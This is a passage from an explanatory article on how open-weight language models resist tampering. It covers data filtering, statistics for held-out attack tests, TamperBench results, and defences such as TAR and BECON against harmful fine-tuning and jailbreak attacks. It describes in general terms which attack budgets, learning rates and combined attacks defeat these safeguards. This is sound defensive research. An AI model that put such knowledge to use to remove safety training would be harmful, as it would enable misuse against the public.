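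They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers related to these threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. One of those defences combined latent adversarial training with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid that defence but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

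All the attacks used the same learning rate, although TAR's resistance had varied widely with that setting. Glarou and Jaggi let the attacker use the fastest learning rate and found much less resistance from filtering alone. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and measure of success, so their results do not contradict each other, but 300 million tokens is not a general estimate of what filtering can withstand.

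Filtering removes knowledge, so it does little against an attacker who supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and placed a scientific abstract containing the answer in each prompt, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models resist these prompts, which suggests that internal training and filtering can cover different attacks. But when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text, every combination of defences failed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the text could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps.

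## Testing resistance to attackers nobody simulated

A developer who claims that a model resists unseen attackers has to test it on attacks left out of training. Such tests often overstate the model's resistance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best withstand several hundred steps.

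### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester draws n attackers at random from a fixed source and the model withstands them all. If a share p of the attackers in that source can beat the model, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest share still possible is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attackers withstood | Failing share could still be |
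|---|---|
| 9 | 28.3% |
| 26 | 10.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that withstands 26 random attackers might still lose to one in ten of the rest. If a model withstands all n attackers in a larger test, the upper bound on the share of attackers that could beat it is close to 3/n, so cutting the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many attackers. If one of the 26 succeeds, the bound rises to 17.0%, and reaching a bound of 1% with one success takes 473 attackers instead of 299.

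As long as the tester draws the attackers after training ends, these numbers do not depend on how complicated the model is, unlike the number of training domains in Dwork and colleagues' theorem.

### Why real attackers are not random draws

The figure of 26 is the number of adversaries in Tamirisa and colleagues' biosecurity tests. Even if TAR had withstood them all, that would have shown less than the table suggests, because the 26 fall into only about five groups by data and method. If attacks in a group always succeed or fail together, the test has five independent results, and even a perfect score would be consistent with TAR failing against as many as 45% of attacks.

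Testers also mostly use published attacks, which the developer has read about too, so a typical suite contains too many attacks the developer has prepared for.

After release, attackers copy methods that work. Suppose only 1% of attack methods beat a model, and somebody publishes one of them. Most people who want to misuse the model may soon be using that method, so close to 100% of attackers could succeed even though still only 1% of methods work. Testing randomly drawn attackers before release can't protect against this, however many are drawn. A test with 26 attackers can therefore establish the 10.9% bound only under favourable conditions.

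### Designing a held-out test

The most informative design leaves whole attack families out of training. A developer with five families can train five models, leaving a different family out each time, and test each model on the family it missed. Leaving out a few variants of every family would only measure how well a model resists new variants of families it was trained on.

Five training runs may take too much computation, so a developer might hold out one family and train once. Adding the held-out family to training before release would probably make the model safer, but the test result would no longer apply to the released model. In earlier experiments, some image classifiers became less resistant to old attacks when training added a new one.

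The training and test attacks can also overlap by accident, as they did when TAR's first tests reused data orders from training. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out a similar problem in a harmful dataset that several defences use. Its sets for safety training, the attack and the final test overlap, so the researchers built three separate ones. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) looked for nine pitfalls in research on language models and security, including leaks between training and test data, and found at least one of the nine in every paper it examined.

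A tester should also search over the attacker's settings. Nguyen and colleagues' defence, BECON, trains a model so that the first steps of harmful fine-tuning barely lower the attacker's loss. They compared it with other defences on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning each model on purely harmful data for different numbers of passes. The table gives the percentage of answers to malicious questions that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

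| Passes through the data | TAR | RepNoise | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 51.9 | 52.5 |

After five passes, BECON looks almost perfect and TAR looks poor. After 100, all four are within four points of one another. The learning rate matters just as much. Raising it fivefold increased BECON's score after five passes from 1.0% to 34.3%.

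The table also overstates RepNoise's resistance, because every entry comes from a single random seed. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-pass attack with two other seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4% and 36.9% instead of 15.7%, while BECON stayed near 25%. At the higher learning rate, RepNoise scored 46.2% and 42.2% with the other seeds instead of 9.6%. The highest of the three scores is the relevant one, since an attacker can keep the best run.

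A model's answers also vary randomly, so it can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. As a result, testers who sample one answer per prompt misclassify 7.6% of prompts, according to *The Instability of Safety* (2025).

The attacked model must also remain useful, or the test will count a damaged model as a successful attack. When Hossain and colleagues let an attacker maximize harmfulness with no other constraint, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%.

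Finally, the tester should choose all the attacks before training starts. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of their 26 adversaries early but added others after those had broken intermediate versions of TAR. Adding them improved the test by making it harder, but once a developer has used an attack to improve a defence, the defence's surviving that attack is weak evidence that it will resist unseen ones.

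Repeated testing causes a similar problem even when nobody trains on the test attacks. If a developer has 20 versions of a defence and each loses to 10.9% of attackers, any one version has a 5% chance of surviving 26 random attackers. If the developer tests every version on a fresh set of 26, there is a 64% chance that at least one survives, and the developer will want to release that version. To keep the 1% bound valid for whichever of the 20 survives, the tester needs 597 attackers per version instead of 299. Alternatively, the tester can keep some attacks in reserve and use them once, on the final model.

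### TamperBench

TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues released in February 2026, applies several of these rules in testing 21 open-weight models, with up to eight billion weights, against nine attacks. For eight of the attacks, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, using earlier results to choose later ones. The ninth, which attacks the model's internal representation of the prompt, ran with fixed settings because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack.

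Hossain and colleagues discarded every attempt that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, then kept the most harmful of the rest. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied with the request and how specific and convincing they were.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller experiments, a 32-billion-weight model scored 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight model scored 0.93, so the larger models were no safer.

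One attack, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models. Other attacks did the most damage to the remaining seven, so a tester who used only the first attack would have underestimated their risk. The nine attacks are still a narrow sample, since eight of them fine-tune the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that research on tampering has mostly studied fine-tuning and that trying every kind of tampering would take too much computation. The technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering tests.

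Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the developers of different defences had published. The undefended model's worst-case score was 0.88. CRL, a defence that groups the model's representations of harmful requests together, lowered it only to 0.87. TAR lowered it to 0.76 but also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of its answers were marked wrong only because of their format, but a grader that ignored format still gave it only 0.24.

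The worst-case score probably understates what TAR achieved. After the hostile attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, while the undefended model refused 10%. Another grader, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task, scored average harmfulness at 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model.

The cap on lost ability may have affected the comparison too. For a model that starts with a score of 0.18, a 10% loss is 0.018, which is roughly the standard error of a score on the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used, so chance alone could have disqualified some successful attacks on TAR.

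Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves, mostly with the settings from the original papers, and applied each to three models. TAR reduced average harmfulness under hostile attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two. Booster, CRL and two other defences changed the undefended score by at most 0.04 on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and average harmfulness was still at least 0.70.

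### Tuning a defence against a weak attack

These defences might have failed because their settings did not suit the models, or because their developers designed them for weaker attackers. To check, Hossain and colleagues weakened the LoRA attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of its data harmful. With 16 examples per step, this attack trains on about 20 harmful examples.

They first searched for the settings that made this weak attack most effective against each undefended model. They then tuned Booster and a second implementation of TAR to resist it. Finally, they searched again for the best weak attack and the best full-strength attack on each tuned model.

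Tuning worked well against the weak attack in some cases. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22. But under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defence on every model, with or without tuning.

The two attacks belong to the same family and were tested on the same models with the same grader. A developer who had tested only the weak attack could have reported that Booster reduced harmfulness eightfold on Qwen3-8B, but almost all of that reduction disappeared with a larger budget. Because the experiment changed both the number of steps and the share of harmful data, we can't tell which mattered more. Harmfulness also rose in all 72 of Zloczower and colleagues' longer runs. The defenses mostly resisted only attacks within the budget that the developer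 had simulated.

### A defence against one family tested on another

A defence can also fail against kinds of attack that were not simulated in training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav report that simple attacks of another kind worked against defences built to resist fine-tuning, raising attack success rates from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, likewise argues that tamper resistance should not be defined only as resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

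Kuo and colleagues then added one of the simple attacks to training. In each round, the developer applies several versions of the attack to the current model, picks the most damaging one, and adjusts the original weights to make the attacked model less harmful. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Defence | Fine-tuning attack | Simple attack |
|---|---|---|
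| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| Simple attack added to training | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| TAR and the simple attack | 43.0 | 67.0 |

On a smaller model with one billion weights, the same training reduced the simple attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. It also reduced the success rate of a second simple attack, which training had not simulated, from 20% to 5%. So some resistance carried over between attacks that work without fine-tuning.

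The model gained no resistance to fine-tuning itself, where the attack success rate barely changed. This is, in effect, a test on a held-out family of attacks. Someone who had held out only variants of the simple attack could have reported a large improvement and missed that the model was as easy to fine-tune as before.

Training against both families gave the best overall protection, but attacks from one family still succeeded 43% of the time and attacks from the other 67%. The fine-tuning attack was also fairly mild, as only 10% of its data were harmful. The extra training made the small model refuse more harmless requests, from none to 11%, although refusals fell from 13.5% to 5% when the researchers started from a model with TAR.

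### What partial resistance is worth

Defenders can reply that a safeguard need not stop every attacker to be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who would use only a small fraction of the computing power it took to train the model. They accept that attackers can eventually get around TAR, but say it increases the initial effort required, and they present it as a supplement to other protections. Qi and colleagues, who found several of TAR's weaknesses, agree that durable safeguards could make attacks harder, but warn against relying too much on current methods.

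On this view, BECON's results in the table of passes through harmful data look better. An attacker needed about 20 passes to get harmful answers a quarter of the time, while five were more than enough against TAR. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. A single worst-case score hides this kind of difference, so *TamperTest*, another testing framework, measures a model's behaviour throughout the attack, not only at the start and end, and combines the results into one score.

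A worst-case standard can also be stricter than a particular use requires. If a company fine-tunes its model for customers on its own servers, it controls the number of steps and can screen the data. Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON in this setting, with harmful examples hidden among school mathematics problems. When 20% of the data were harmful, the model gave harmful answers 3.7% of the time with BECON and 23.9% with ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful data from a collection that BECON had not trained on, the figures were 2.5% and 11.3%. BECON fails after 100 passes through purely harmful data, but that matters little here because no customer could run that attack.

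CRL similarly helps people who weaken a safeguard by accident. In TamperBench, fine-tuning on harmless text raised average harmfulness to 0.35 for the undefended model and 0.26 for the CRL-defended model, even though CRL did nothing against hostile attacks.

The argument from cost is weaker for open-weight models, because a single attacker can share an altered copy with everyone else. Altering a model must therefore cost enough to deter the most determined attacker who might share the result, and so far the cost is low. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' tests of filtered models cost about $200. Each step would cost more on a larger model, but according to the post, nobody knows how the number of steps needed grows with model size for different safeguards. Glarou and Jaggi's measurements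 cover one defence and models of up to about a billion weights.

Even the figures researchers have already reported for the effort an attack takes are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues tried to rank earlier work by the number of fine-tuning steps in each test, but the tests differed in their models, data and number of examples per step. Comparisons would be easier if researchers also reported the attacker's budget in computation or money.
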